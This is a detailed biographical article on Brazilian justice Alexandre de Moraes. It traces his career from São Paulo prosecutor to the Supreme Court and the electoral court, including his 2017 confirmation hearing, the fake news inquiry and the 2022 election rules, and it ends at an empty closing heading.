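# Alexandre de Moraes: career from São Paulo prosecutor and law professor to Brazil's Supreme Court and electoral court

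## Prosecutor, law professor and first public posts, to 2014

Alexandre de Moraes, born in São Paulo on 13 December 1968, is a Brazilian constitutional lawyer. He has sat on Brazil's Supreme Court since March 2017 and presided over the country's electoral court from August 2022 to June 2024. Before joining the Supreme Court, he worked as a prosecutor, a law teacher, a state and city secretary, a lawyer in private practice and a federal minister.

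Brazil's highest court is the Supreme Federal Court (STF, from its Portuguese initials). Its eleven justices decide whether laws and official acts comply with the constitution, and they also try senior officials for crimes. The president nominates each justice. Senator Eduardo Braga set out the rules in his report on Moraes's nomination, in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 4ª Reunião* (2017). At the time, a nominee had to be over 35 and under 65 (a 2022 amendment raised the upper limit to 70), with notable legal knowledge and a spotless reputation. The Senate's justice committee questions the nominee in public, and the full Senate then votes in secret. Approval requires an absolute majority, 41 of 81 senators. Justices must retire at 75. Congresso em Foco (2017), a news site that covers Congress, reported that the Senate had approved every nominee for more than a century.

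The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs Brazil's elections, makes rules for them and judges disputes about them. Under Article 119 of the constitution, the STF elects three of the TSE's seven members from among its own justices. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the top court for non-constitutional law, elects two of its own, and Brazil's president appoints two lawyers from names put forward by the STF. Members serve two-year terms, with no more than two in a row. They elect the TSE's president, who must be an STF justice and by custom is the next in line.

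Moraes began his career in the São Paulo branch of the Public Prosecutor's Office (Ministério Público), which is independent of the government and the courts. The office brings criminal cases and sues on behalf of public interests such as health and consumer protection. Each state has its own branch, which recruits by competitive exam.

### Prosecutor, then teacher

He received his law degree from the University of São Paulo (USP) in 1990. The Superior Tribunal Militar, Brazil's top military court, gives that date in a notice of his swearing-in that reuses the STF's text. In 1991 he passed the exam for the São Paulo state prosecutors. He told the senators who questioned him in 2017 that he had placed first, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2017). *Apresentação da palestra do Ministro Alexandre de Moraes* (2023), by the STJ judge Luis Felipe Salomão, gives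 the same ranking, but Salomão was introducing a friend, so it adds little evidence. The state prosecutors' association, which Braga quoted, is a better source for the ranking because its members were well placed to know.

His first permanent post, in 1992, was in the small town of Aguaí. In 1995 or 1996 the office created a special group for public health and consumer cases, and he told the senators that he was its first prosecutor. Brazilian courts still hear many cases about whether the state must pay for one patient's treatment. Moraes said he had taught ever since his work in the group that whoever brings such a case should identify the budget line that could cover the treatment, because otherwise the judge takes the money from some other patient without knowing whom.

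He began teaching at university about nine years into his career as a prosecutor. He told the senators that he had taught at USP and at Mackenzie Presbyterian University, a private university in São Paulo, for "more than two decades, since 2000". The duration and the start date conflict, and 2000 is the safer date. The constitution bars prosecutors from other public functions but makes an exception for teaching, so he could do both. He remained a prosecutor until 2002, when he joined the state government.

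Moraes first published his textbook *Direito Constitucional* in 1997, before he taught at either university. It had reached its 32nd edition when Braga reported in 2017. Moraes has said that his books have sold more than 700,000 copies in total.

Moraes received his doctorate from USP in 2000 and his livre-docência, a Brazilian qualification above the doctorate that senior university posts require, in 2002. Congresso em Foco found that his entry on Lattes, the national database of academic CVs, and the text he sent to the Senate both listed a postdoctorate at USP from 1997 to 2000. That postdoctorate would have begun a year before his doctorate did. Moraes conceded that he didn't hold the title and said his office had made a mistake in filling in the form. Braga's summary omits the postdoctorate.

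### What the thesis proposed

Dalmo Dallari, a well-known USP law professor, supervised Moraes's doctorate and wrote the preface to the resulting book, *Jurisdição Constitucional e Tribunais Constitucionais* (2000). Moraes compared how the United States, Germany, Austria, France, Portugal and Brazil check laws against their constitutions. He concluded that the STF should become a European-style constitutional court.

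Roughly speaking, in the United States model any judge can refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution, and the Supreme Court is at the end of the ordinary line of appeals. In the model that Austria adopted in 1920, largely the work of the jurist Hans Kelsen, one specialised court outside that line can strike laws down. Brazil combines the two. Any judge can set a law aside in the case at hand, and the STF can strike it down for everyone. The STF also hears appeals and holds criminal trials.

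Under Moraes's plan, as he summarised it to the senators, the executive, the legislature and the judiciary would all have had a part in choosing the court's justices. Each justice would have served a single fixed term of ten to twelve years. The plan would also have added professional requirements and new bars on who could serve, including one on presidential appointees that his opponents held against him in 2017.

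None of these proposals became law, and under the 2017 rules he could serve up to 26 years on the court. He told the senators that he saw nothing incoherent in defending a change while accepting a seat under the existing system, since his proposals were academic and other nominees had their own. That seems fair as far as the length of the term goes, because a scholar who would prefer shorter terms has no duty to refuse a seat on the court.

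### Secretary of Justice and head of FEBEM

Moraes's first government post was São Paulo's Secretary of Justice and Defence of Citizenship, from 2002 to 2005, and he became Secretary of Public Security only in 2015. Braga took these posts and dates from the CV that Moraes sent to the Senate. Some accounts wrongly make him security secretary in 2002, and the military court's notice wrongly gives him a second term as Secretary of Justice in 2015–2016. The security secretary commands the state's police, while the justice department dealt with consumer protection, land reform, LGBT rights and the land claims of quilombolas, the descendants of communities founded by escaped slaves.

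From August 2004 to May 2005 he also ran FEBEM, the state foundation that detained young offenders. He took over under Governor Geraldo Alckmin, amid torture complaints, riots and escapes. In February 2005 he dismissed 1,751 monitors at once, nearly a fifth of the foundation's roughly 9,000 workers. He said he had to remove the institution's "rotten part". Some of the dismissed monitors had won their jobs by public exam.

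The labour courts annulled the dismissals. *Demissões feitas por Moraes na Febem em 2005 causam prejuízo* (2017), a news report that survives as a repost on a blog, describes what happened next. About 1,300 of the workers gradually got their jobs back, and the dispute reached the STF, which sided with them. Lawsuits for back pay and damages followed. The largest, which the union brought for some 900 employees, stood at R$38 million in October 2016, or about R$42,000 each. The workers won in the first court, but in 2017 the foundation was still contesting the sum and had paid nothing.

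Moraes replied that the final bill would be zero because the employees would have to return their severance. He added that prosecutors had examined the matter and shelved it seven years earlier. The foundation was less confident, saying only that it was waiting for the courts to set the amount. Even if Moraes turns out to be right about the money, his reply did not address the annulment. The courts, including the Supreme Court he was about to join, had held that he, a constitutional lawyer, had carried out an unlawful mass dismissal.

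The problem behind it was real, though. In March 2005, after a weekend of riots and escapes, Amnesty International, in *Brazil*, condemned the reported rape of a teacher whom rioters had taken hostage, and warned the authorities not to use the violence as an excuse to weaken the fight against torture. In October 2006 it welcomed the conviction of 14 current and former FEBEM employees for involvement in torture. Rights groups gave Moraes some credit, telling Adusp (2006), the magazine of USP's teachers' association, that he had guaranteed them access to inspect the units and that they lost it under his successor, Berenice Gianella.

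Nine months was too short to fix FEBEM. In November 2005, about six months after Moraes left, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered protective measures for the young people in FEBEM's Tatuapé complex. *Complejo de Tatuapé de FEBEM*, a case summary by the human rights lawyers' group CEJIL, records that the measures stayed in force until November 2008.

### The justice council and city hall

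Moraes went from FEBEM to the National Justice Council (CNJ), a new body that oversees the administration and discipline of Brazil's courts. Congress had created it by constitutional amendment in 2004, and many judges resisted it. Its members, like STF justices, need the Senate's approval. Moraes recalled in 2017 that at his 2005 hearing he had promised the senators full independence from the state government he was leaving. He served one term on the council, from 2005 to 2007.

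The first council is best known for banning nepotism in the courts. Brazilian judges had been free to give well-paid posts of trust in their courts to wives, children and in-laws, until Resolution 7 of 2005 forbade this for spouses and relatives up to the third degree. The STF later extended the principle to the whole of government in a binding precedent, and lawyers still cite the two together, as in the exam notes *Informativo Estratégico STF 1194* (2025). The council also pressed courts to promote judges on objective criteria and to follow the rule that reserves merit promotion for the most senior fifth of candidates.

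It is hard to tell how much of this was Moraes's doing. Salomão, who led a judges' association at the time, called him the council's "great articulator" and credited him with a direct or indirect part in several of its precedents. But he said this 18 years later in a speech praising Moraes, and the council decides by collective vote. Moraes kept up his interest in the subject, publishing an article on nepotism in the judiciary in 2008 and another on the limits of the CNJ's powers in 2015. In the second, he objected to the council deciding constitutional questions by administrative means.

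In 2007 he moved to São Paulo's city government under Mayor Gilberto Kassab. He was Secretary of Transport until 2010 and also held the Services portfolio from 2009, and the press called him a "super-secretary".

BuzzFeed Brasil reported that Moraes bought eight properties for R$4.5 million between 2006 and 2009, while he served on the CNJ and then in the city government. Moraes answered that he had paid for them with his earnings as a prosecutor and professor and from book sales, and that he had declared every purchase to the tax authorities. Congresso em Foco, which relayed both the report and his reply, mentioned no resulting legal case.

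### Private practice and its clients

From 2010 to 2014 Moraes practised law through his own firm, Alexandre de Moraes Sociedade de Advogados. His critics later drew attention to its client list. A polemic on the legal news site ConJur (2023) attacks him for the kind of law he practised "in the intervals of his public life".

His most damaging client was Transcooper, a cooperative of van operators in São Paulo. In 2015 the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* reported that Moraes had defended it in 123 cases. The authorities suspected the cooperative of links to the First Command of the Capital (PCC), Brazil's most powerful criminal gang, and Moraes was by then in charge of the state's police. He replied that he had represented only the cooperative itself, never the individuals under suspicion, and only in civil and administrative cases.

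He told the senators in 2017 that the cases were compensation claims after traffic accidents, such as a passenger hurt when a driver braked hard, and that he had not handled them directly. He traced the suspicion to 2014, when a state deputy borrowed one of the cooperative's garages for a campaign meeting. Two attendees were under police investigation for ties to organised crime. According to Moraes, nobody proved anything against the deputy, the cooperative or the firm.

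He also sued eight websites that had called him a lawyer for the PCC. A São Paulo judge ordered the pages taken down in February 2015, and the state appeal court unanimously upheld the order that July. The rulings rejected the claim that he worked for the gang, but they did not change the facts of the 123 cases, and Moraes has never denied that Transcooper was a client.

Critics also said his work for politicians had brought him too close to people he might one day have to judge. In 2014 he defended Eduardo Cunha, then a federal deputy, before the STF on a charge of using a false document, and the court acquitted Cunha. By 2017 Cunha was in prison in a separate corruption case. Also in 2014, Aécio Neves's presidential campaign paid Moraes's firm more than R$360,000 for what Moraes described as advice on constitutional and administrative law. Neves later sat on the Senate committee that questioned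 Moraes.

The largest sum came from JHSF, a property company. In August 2016, when Moraes was Minister of Justice, federal police searching its offices found records of R$4 million in payments to his firm between 2010 and 2014. Senator Vanessa Grazziotin pointed out at the hearing that he had been the city's transport secretary until June 2010, and that press reports linked JHSF to a development involving his department. Moraes said that his firm had contracts, invoices and tax declarations for all the payments, but that a confidentiality clause kept him from describing the services. He said that the police had sent the papers to the STF because he was a minister, and that the court had immediately shelved the matter in September 2016 for lack of any sign of a crime. Grazziotin replied that the file had since gone to federal prosecutors, and asked the committee to wait until it had seen the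 file. The committee voted against her request. Moraes insisted that no investigation of him had ever existed.

He suspended his legal practice on 1 January 2015, the day he took over São Paulo's public security department, and left the firm permanently in May 2016.

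## Security secretary, Minister of Justice and nominee to the Supreme Court, 2015–2017

On 1 January 2015 Moraes returned to state government as São Paulo's Secretary of Public Security, again under Geraldo Alckmin. He commanded the Military Police, who patrol the streets and control crowds, and the Civil Police, who investigate crimes. That year he joined Alckmin's party, the centre-right Brazilian Social Democracy Party (PSDB). He had earlier belonged to the DEM and the PMDB.

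### The São Paulo police

Homicides fell during his tenure, according to official statistics that Congresso em Foco summarised in 2017. Over the same period, critics accused the Military Police of killing more people. A count by the broadcaster TV Globo attributed one in four killings in the state in 2015 to military police officers. The fall in homicides doesn't answer the complaint about the police, because their share of killings can grow while the total shrinks. More than 20 people died in massacres in Osasco, Barueri and Carapicuíba, on the edge of the state capital, and investigators found signs that police officers had taken part.

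Another complaint was that the police took sides at protests. At the 2017 Senate hearing, Senator Lindbergh Farias of the Workers' Party (PT) told Moraes that he had marched in São Paulo against the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff, a member of his party, and that the police had thrown bombs at a march where nobody was breaking anything. At marches for the impeachment, he said, officers took selfies with the demonstrators. He also raised a complaint from IBCCRIM, an institute of criminal law specialists, that the police had acted without a court order when they cleared some of the state schools that students had occupied.

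Farias asked several questions at once, and Moraes had five minutes to answer. In the Senado Federal transcript, he addresses prisons, indigenous land and his own impartiality, but not the protests or the schools.

He said more about custody hearings, which São Paulo introduced in February 2015 at the urging of the National Justice Council. Police must bring anyone they catch in the act before a judge within 24 hours, and a forensic doctor checks for signs of abuse. Moraes called this a "social habeas corpus" and said it reduced both arbitrary arrests and police violence. By his figures, judges held about 14,000 such hearings in the state in 2015 and released 45% of the detainees pending trial. On the first day he watched one judge deal with the theft of a bottle of cachaça, then a shampoo, then a litre of yoghurt. The hearings were a real reform that protects people in custody, but the critics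 were mostly complaining about police shootings in the street, which the hearings don't address.

Press profiles also link Moraes's rise to a case in which police under his command caught a man who had hacked the phone of Marcela Temer, the then vice-president's wife, and blackmailed her. Moraes, however, told the senators that the usual extortion team had handled the case in the usual way.

### Minister of Justice

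On 12 May 2016 the Senate suspended Rousseff to put her on trial. Vice-President Michel Temer took over and made Moraes Minister of Justice the same day. The ministry oversees the Federal Police, who were then working on Operation Car Wash (Lava Jato), an investigation into bribes around the state oil company Petrobras that had reached politicians in most of the large parties.

Shortly before the Rio Olympics, the Federal Police arrested a group of suspected Islamic State sympathisers in Operation Hashtag. Senator Regina Sousa of the PT later called the operation a spectacle and said she understood that the men were free again. Moraes replied that prosecutors had charged nine of the eleven men and that all nine were still in prison. He defended the law behind the arrests, which makes preparing a terrorist act a crime, arguing that without it the police would have to wait for an attempt.

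His best-known misstep as minister came that September, at a political event in Ribeirão Preto, in São Paulo state. He told members of a political movement that there had been an operation the week before and that there would be more that week, adding, "When you see it this week, you'll remember me." The next day the Federal Police arrested Antonio Palocci, a former PT minister from Ribeirão Preto. Wálter Maierovitch, a jurist and former national anti-drugs secretary whom Farias quoted at the hearing, said Moraes had gone there to support the PSDB's candidate against the PT's, and that the episode raised a serious suspicion of electoral manipulation.

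Moraes named nobody in the remark, but as the minister in charge of the Federal Police he gave his audience good reason to think he knew another operation was coming, even if anyone might have guessed it so soon after the last one. When Sousa asked him at the hearing about leaks from Car Wash in general, he said that all leaks of confidential information were criminal and should be investigated.

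She also asked why four Federal Police investigators had left Car Wash. Moraes said that each had requested a promotion or a transfer, and that he had given the operation more staff and money. He added that the two prosecutors who coordinated it had praised his record and his nomination.

### The prison killings

In the first weeks of 2017, more than 100 inmates died in violence in Brazil's prisons. The violence began at the Anísio Jobim complex in Manaus, in the Amazon. Moraes firmly denied that a gang war was behind the killings there. It then emerged that members of a local gang, Família do Norte, had killed 56 inmates from the PCC, the São Paulo gang.

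The following week the violence reached the northern state of Roraima. Moraes denied that the state had asked for federal help to secure its prisons. Congresso em Foco reported that Governor Suely Campos then published her letter asking for the National Force, a federal reserve of police officers, along with his refusal. There may have been good reasons to refuse, but the documents showed that she had asked.

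Farias asked at the hearing whether all this embarrassed him. Moraes said it did not, because the prison crisis was chronic and he had started working on it before the killings. Work on a National Security Plan had begun on 30 May 2016, less than three weeks after he took office, and prisons were one of its three pillars. In his view, earlier governments had wrongly treated prisons as separate from public security. He also cited federal transfers to the states for prisons, which rose from R$40 million in 2014 to R$54 million in 2015 and R$1.2 billion in 2016.

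The increase was very large, though some of the credit belongs to the STF, which in 2015 had ordered the government to stop holding back the prison fund. It also doesn't address the complaint that the minister had told the public things about Manaus and Roraima that turned out to be wrong.

His views on imprisonment were milder than his reputation suggested. He told the senators that Brazil "arrests a lot, but arrests badly", filling its jails with small-time drug dealers while warrants for murderers and major traffickers went unserved. In late 2016 he had proposed non-custodial sentences for about 1,900 women imprisoned for minor trafficking who had children aged up to 12. Maierovitch, by contrast, remembered a minister who had called in the press to watch him cut down cannabis plants in Paraguay. When a member of the public asked about his supposed plan to wipe out cannabis in South America,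 Moraes said he had never announced one and called the idea ridiculous.

### From Zavascki's death to the hearing

On 19 January 2017 Justice Teori Zavascki died in a plane crash off Paraty, on the coast of Rio de Janeiro state. He had been the rapporteur, or justice in charge, of the STF's Car Wash cases, so his successor mattered to much of the political class. Temer's spokesman announced the choice of Moraes on 6 February, citing the minister's "strong academic and professional credentials" (Chagas and Richter, 2017, *Alexandre de Moraes must stand a confirmation hearing at Senate*).

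Moraes left the PSDB the next day and took leave from the ministry to seek votes, as a police strike was causing a security crisis in the state of Espírito Santo. That week he dined with a group of senators on a colleague's houseboat in Brasília. The STF had convicted one of the guests, and several others were under investigation there. Moraes called the dinner an "informal hearing" and said he hadn't known it would be on a boat.

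Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 8, de 2017* (2017), the official log of the nomination, records that the president's message arrived on 7 February and that Senator Eduardo Braga presented his favourable report to the justice committee on 14 February. Government allies tried to hold the hearing the next day, according to Congresso em Foco, but the opposition objected and the committee kept the hearing on 21 February.

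By then Moraes had the backing of the national associations of judges and prosecutors and of the director of his law school at USP. But the school's student union, the Centro Acadêmico XI de Agosto, helped deliver a petition against him with some 270,000 signatures.

The hearing on 21 February lasted about 12 hours, and 33 senators spoke, though at one point Farias counted only eight in the room. The opposition first tried three times to postpone it and failed each time. One attempt was over Moraes's wife, Viviane Barci de Moraes, a partner in a law firm. Nominees must declare relatives whose work is linked to their own, and he had declared none. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues said that Edson Fachin, the previous nominee, had listed even a cousin. Moraes answered that Fachin had practised law alongside his relatives, whereas a private lawyer's work had no link with a minister's. He promised to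 withdraw from every case in which his wife or her firm acted, as the law already required.

Much of the day concerned what kind of judge he would be. Moraes devoted a large part of his opening statement to judicial activism. He accepted that judges could fill a gap when the constitution orders Congress to pass a law and Congress fails to do so. But he said that they could not replace a legitimate choice by the legislature, and that leaving a law as it stands may be such a choice.

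Senator Lasier Martins pressed him on whether convicts should go to prison after losing their first appeal. The Supreme Court had allowed this by six votes to five, so the vote of Zavascki's successor could reverse the ruling. Moraes said he had considered the practice constitutional since 1998, because only the trial court and the first appeal court weigh the evidence.

Moraes had closed his opening statement by declaring his devotion to individual liberties, including freedom of expression. Soon afterwards, he complained of false stories about himself. He said that the internet spread slander that was almost impossible to remove, and that everyone would at some point have to think about a reasonable balance.

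### A minister among suspects

Farias objected to the timing of the nomination rather than to party membership as such, since several respected justices had come from politics. Car Wash suspects had mentioned Temer in plea-bargain testimony, and by Farias's count five of Moraes's fellow ministers were under investigation. The operation also involved two of Moraes's former clients, Eduardo Cunha and Aécio Neves. Farias invited Moraes to calm the country by promising to stay out of all Car Wash cases.

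Moraes would not promise that. He said that four of the sitting justices had held government posts or been politically active before their appointments, and that none had lost their independence. He also said that 45% of justices since the 1940s had come straight from the executive or the legislature.

He also argued that, contrary to press reports, he would not be the reviser for the Car Wash cases, the justice who checks the rapporteur's work before a trial, unless a case went to the full court. Most STF cases go to one of two five-member panels. Zavascki's seat was now in the First Panel, while the Car Wash cases were in the Second, where Fachin had taken over as rapporteur and Celso de Mello was the reviser. No Car Wash case was pending before the full court, and Moraes would act as reviser there only at the end of a case. Congresso em Foco's *Senado ignora polêmicas e garante 26 anos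 de STF* (2017) confirmed that the Car Wash cases had already passed to Fachin.

This refutes the most specific charge, that Temer was putting his own man in control of the investigation, but the broader concern remains. Rodrigues asked whether Moraes would recuse himself if the STF had to rule on a pending suit to annul the 2014 election of Rousseff and Temer, which could have removed Temer from the presidency. Moraes said only that he would apply the recusal rules case by case.

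The senators were hardly neutral either. Congresso em Foco counted at least 21 members and substitutes of the committee that questioned Moraes who were under investigation at the STF. Any nominee would have faced the same problem.

### The thesis against the nominee

In his 2000 doctoral thesis, Moraes had proposed barring from the STF anyone who held or had held a position of trust in the executive during the term of the president making the choice, a rule that would have prevented Temer from choosing him. The proposed ban also covered elected politicians and the prosecutor-general. It was meant to avoid any "demonstration of political gratitude" and any commitment that might compromise the court's independence.

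Moraes replied that the thesis had proposed the ban as part of a wider redesign of the court. He quoted the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio on respect for the rules of the game and said he was following the constitution as it stood.

Senator Vanessa Grazziotin told Moraes that he had made the best argument against his own nomination. She read out an article he had published in 2014, which still warned against using STF seats for party politics. She said she was asking who was fit to be selected, not how the selection should be made.

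She had the stronger argument. Unlike the proposal for fixed terms, the ban rested on the claim that gratitude might bias the judgment of people in exactly his position, and the truth of that claim doesn't depend on which rules are in force. Moraes could have said that he had changed his mind. He came closest to that when he asked the senators to check the record for whether justices had in fact sided with the presidents who chose them. This was a better argument than the one about rules, though it also counts against his thesis.

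### The Spanish passages

The third objection concerned his book *Direitos Humanos Fundamentais*, first published in 1997 and by then in its 11th edition. Congresso em Foco reported that it reproduces passages from a work by the Spanish jurist Francisco Rubio Llorente without marking them as quotations. The news site Jornalistas Livres then accused Moraes of misusing a text by Vicente Greco Filho, a colleague at USP. Two PT deputies and a lawyer complained to USP's ethics council and asked the prosecutor-general to pursue Moraes for breach of copyright.

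Moraes called the accusation false and defamatory and said, without naming anyone, that it was invented by someone who had failed to win a teaching post at USP. He said that Rubio Llorente's book was a collection of public rulings by Spain's Constitutional Court, and that only the preface was the author's own expression. He defined plagiarism as taking an author's ideas without citation, and said that he had taken no ideas and had cited the book. He had earlier said in his defence that he listed the works he used at the end of his books.

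Rodrigues, who had the two texts in front of him, said they matched word for word. He said he was not alleging a crime but raising an academic question, because Brazilian citation standards seemed to call for quotation marks even if the words came from a court. Moraes answered in one sentence that he had followed all the editorial rules.

His account looks like a strong defence against a copyright claim, since court rulings are public texts. It is a weaker defence against a charge of plagiarism, which in the ordinary academic sense covers wording as well as ideas, because readers can't tell from a bibliography entry which sentences are someone else's.

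### The votes and the oath

The committee approved him that night by 19 votes to 7. The full Senate confirmed him on 22 February by 55 to 13; he needed 41 votes. Nearly half of the senators present faced criminal accusations before the court he was joining, according to Congresso em Foco's *Quase metade dos senadores investigados no STF participou da escolha*.

Moraes took the oath on 22 March 2017, with Temer in the audience, and by custom gave no speech. He may serve until 2043. He took over Zavascki's cases other than Car Wash. One concerned whether possessing drugs for personal use should remain a crime. Three justices had already voted to decriminalise it when Zavascki suspended the judgment to study the case, and Moraes now had to act before the judgment could resume.

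## Supreme Court inquiries and the presidency of the electoral court, 2017 to June 2024

Moraes had been one of the STF's eleven justices for two years when the court's president, Dias Toffoli, put him in charge of a new investigation. Toffoli opened it on his own initiative on 14 March 2019. The investigation, Inquiry 4781 or the "fake news inquiry", covers fraudulent reports, false accusations and threats against the court, its justices and their families.

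### The fake news inquiry

Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing former army captain, had become president that January, and his supporters often attacked the STF online. Car Wash prosecutors were also pressing the court, which was about to decide whether some corruption cases belonged in the electoral courts. *Limites à liberdade de expressão*, by Napolitano, Laurentiis and Stroppa, lists some of the more extreme attacks on the court: an explosive device thrown from a car, a threat to shoot someone in the back, a comment urging the rape and murder of justices' daughters, and false claims tying eight of the eleven justices to international drug trafficking.

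In Brazil the police or prosecutors normally investigate crimes, and the STF normally chooses a rapporteur by draw. Toffoli bypassed both practices by relying on Article 43 of the court's internal rules, which lets the court's president open an inquiry into crimes committed on its premises or delegate the task to another justice. A small party, Rede Sustentabilidade, challenged him within days in a constitutional suit, ADPF 572. Brasil de Fato, a news site, reported that Rede objected that no draw had been held and that prosecutors had not first requested an inquiry. The party also argued that nothing had happened on the premises and that Toffoli's order named neither a place nor any suspects, as Mendes (2023) recorded in his vote in *ADPF 572 MC / DF*.

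The critics' best example came soon after, on 15 April 2019, when Moraes, as rapporteur, ordered the magazine Crusoé and the news site O Antagonista to take down an article or pay R$100,000 a day. The article reported that Marcelo Odebrecht, whose construction company was at the centre of Car Wash, had told investigators that "the friend of the friend of my father" in a 2007 email was Toffoli. It did not accuse Toffoli of wrongdoing. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists (2019), Moraes acted at Toffoli's request and also told the police to question the article's authors within 72 hours.

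The prosecutor-general, Raquel Dodge, asked him to withdraw the order. She argued that separate bodies accuse, defend and judge, and that the one that judges can't also investigate. *Brazil top court criticized for order to block news stories* (Gardiner, 2019) reported that at least four justices had criticised the order, including Marco Aurélio Mello, who called it censorship. According to Fox News' *Brazil judge reverses order censoring news sites*, Moraes refused Dodge's request on the Wednesday and revoked the order the next day, after confirming that the document behind the article existed.

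Moraes still defended the original order the following week. Crusoé's *Moraes usa nota de Dodge para defender censura* reports that he attributed the order to a note from Dodge's office. The magazine had written that the document had reached her office, and she had denied receiving it. Her denial gave him no reason to think the document itself was false, and he had ordered the whole article taken down before finding out whether it was.

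### The court upholds its own inquiry

The full STF ruled on ADPF 572 on 18 June 2020, three weeks after police raided businessmen, bloggers and politicians allied to Bolsonaro. Ten of the eleven justices, including Moraes and Toffoli, upheld the inquiry. Edson Fachin, the suit's rapporteur, reasoned that the constitution forbids censorship in advance but allows punishment afterwards, and that nobody may use free speech to destroy the democracy that protects it. Some justices added that the police and prosecutors have no monopoly on investigating, since the central bank and the tax authority also investigate.

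The majority also set limits on the inquiry. Prosecutors had to be able to follow it, and it could not cover journalism or ordinary posts unless they were part of schemes for financing and mass distribution. The new prosecutor-general, Augusto Aras, had asked for similar limits. In his oral argument, which the federal prosecutors' service (MPF) published, he accepted the inquiry and asked for the right to take part in it.

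Marco Aurélio dissented alone. "The victim cannot open an inquiry," he said, and he called this one an end-of-the-world inquiry without limits, Brasil de Fato reported.

The vote settled whether the inquiry was legal but could not resolve Dodge's objection, because justices who might have been victims of the attacks under investigation were ruling on the inquiry, and Brazil has no higher court to review their decision. Napolitano and colleagues accept that the inquiry was an important defence of democracy in an exceptional moment. They criticise the court for skipping the proportionality test it had used in an earlier hate-speech case, and for leaving people unsure which strong opinions about public figures they can safely voice.

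The inquiry kept growing. In August 2021 the TSE, under Justice Luís Roberto Barroso, voted unanimously to send the STF a complaint against President Bolsonaro over his claims about the voting system, according to Cleber Toledo's *TSE reage a falácias, manda notícia-crime ao STF e vai investigar Bolsonaro*. The complaint went to Moraes, who was by then a member of the TSE. He made Bolsonaro a subject of the inquiry that week.

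In March 2022, again as an STF rapporteur, he ordered the messaging app Telegram suspended across Brazil because it had ignored orders to block accounts. Bolsonaro called the order inadmissible. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, blamed a problem with email and promised to do better. Moraes lifted the order within days, after the company complied.

In May 2023, Moraes took the inquiry further from its origins. Congress was debating a bill to regulate platforms, and Google was campaigning against it. Moraes ordered Google and other companies to remove advertisements and texts attacking the bill, and told the police to question their executives. In the order, the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *INQ 4781 / DF* (2023), he cited a university study which suggested that Google was using search results to turn people against the bill, and wrote that this conduct was fully connected to the inquiry. He was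 president of the TSE at the time but signed as STF rapporteur. Opposing a bill is not a threat to judges or democratic institutions, which the 2020 ruling concerned, although a company spending money to sway opinion on a large scale does resemble the schemes that ruling had mentioned.

Moraes has suspended hundreds of social media accounts since 2019, most of them pro-Bolsonaro, according to DefesaNet's *The judge who would rule the internet*. The exact number is unknown because the court keeps the inquiry sealed, and users often don't learn why they lost their accounts. This secrecy also makes it hard for his defenders to show that he has stayed within the limits his colleagues set.

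### President of the electoral court

Moraes became president of the TSE on 16 August 2022, less than seven weeks before a general election. Bolsonaro was seeking a second term against Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party, who had been president from 2003 to 2010. Bolsonaro and 22 state governors attended Moraes's inauguration. The Pacto pela Democracia (2022), a network of more than 200 civil-society groups, gave Moraes a letter supporting the TSE's preparations for the election.

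The speech was largely a defence of the electronic voting machines that Bolsonaro had attacked. Moraes (2022), in *Discurso de Posse na Presidência do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral*, recalled his time as an electoral prosecutor in Aguaí, when people could still tamper with paper ballots. He pointed out that the president and the governors in the room owed their offices to some 180 million votes cast on the machines in 2018.

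He also said the electoral courts would intervene in the campaign as little as possible, because voters need a free debate and the constitution forbids prior censorship. But he added that "freedom of expression is not freedom of aggression" and promised "swift, firm and implacable" intervention against false or fraudulent news, so how much the courts intervened would depend on what counted as false.

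The TSE took a broad view of disinformation in October, when it gave Twitter 24 hours to take down a video about corruption during Lula's presidency and banned similar posts. The rapporteur, Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, had declined to remove the video, made by the production company Brasil Paralelo, because he saw nothing untrue in it. Itabira Online reported that the full court overruled him. Moraes, one of the four judges in the majority, said the video manipulated true premises to produce "second-generation disinformation". Brasil Paralelo called the ruling censorship.

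The majority's concern is understandable, since a film can mislead without making a false statement. But a standard that covers true statements requires judges to decide what voters should conclude from them. That is far from minimal intervention, especially when the judges disagree.

### The October 2022 resolution

On 20 October, ten days before the run-off between Lula and Bolsonaro, the TSE approved new rules with Moraes as both president and rapporteur. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução de 20 de outubro de 2022* (2022) banned the sharing of statements about the electoral process that were knowingly false or "gravely decontextualised". Platforms had two hours to remove a post after the court ordered it down. The limit was one hour from two days before the vote until three days after it. Platforms that missed the deadline faced a fine of R$100,000 to R$150,000 an hour.

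Article 3 allowed the court's president to extend a ruling of the full court to identical posts elsewhere, without a new case. Moraes explained that by the time someone won the removal of a lie, others had often already copied it (Peduzzi, 2022). The president needed an earlier decision by the full court, so he could not delete posts at will, as some accounts suggest. Article 5 gave him more power by letting him suspend access to a platform that repeatedly disobeyed for up to 24 hours, and double the period for each further breach. Article 4 provided for the temporary suspension of accounts that persistently published false or decontextualised information about the electoral process.

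Moraes said that complaints of disinformation sent to the platforms had risen by 1,671% since the previous elections, according to Congresso em Foco. The court therefore had far more complaints to handle, but the increase doesn't measure the growth in false content, because people may also have become more willing to report it.

Aras asked the STF the next day to suspend parts of the resolution. He argued that only Congress could create such bans and fines, that suspending an account restrained future speech, and that Article 3 gave one judge work that belonged to all seven of the electoral court's judges. Fachin refused. In a passage that the MPF later reproduced, he wrote that the STF should defer to the electoral court so close to the run-off and allow it some regulatory experimentation. The full STF backed him before the run-off.

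The final ruling, on 19 December 2023, upheld the whole resolution. Global Freedom of Expression's *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022* (2025) sets out the opinions. Fachin found no censorship because the court acted only after publication and only during elections. He said that judges could not wait during an election for Congress to vote on pending bills. André Mendonça, whom Bolsonaro had appointed, would have struck down Articles 4 and 5. He argued that the law should judge conduct, and that suspending an account blocks everything its owner might post there next.

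Mendonça was right about account suspensions. Fachin's answer works for posts that are already public, but a suspension also blocks future ones. The case for the resolution is stronger on speed, because a correction that arrives after polling day is of little use to voters.

Moraes took part in the final ruling and called the resolution a tool of democratic self-defence. The STF has long allowed its justices to vote on rules they wrote at the TSE, and the vote was not close, but Moraes still had a say in whether his own rules were constitutional.

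### The run-off and the voting machines

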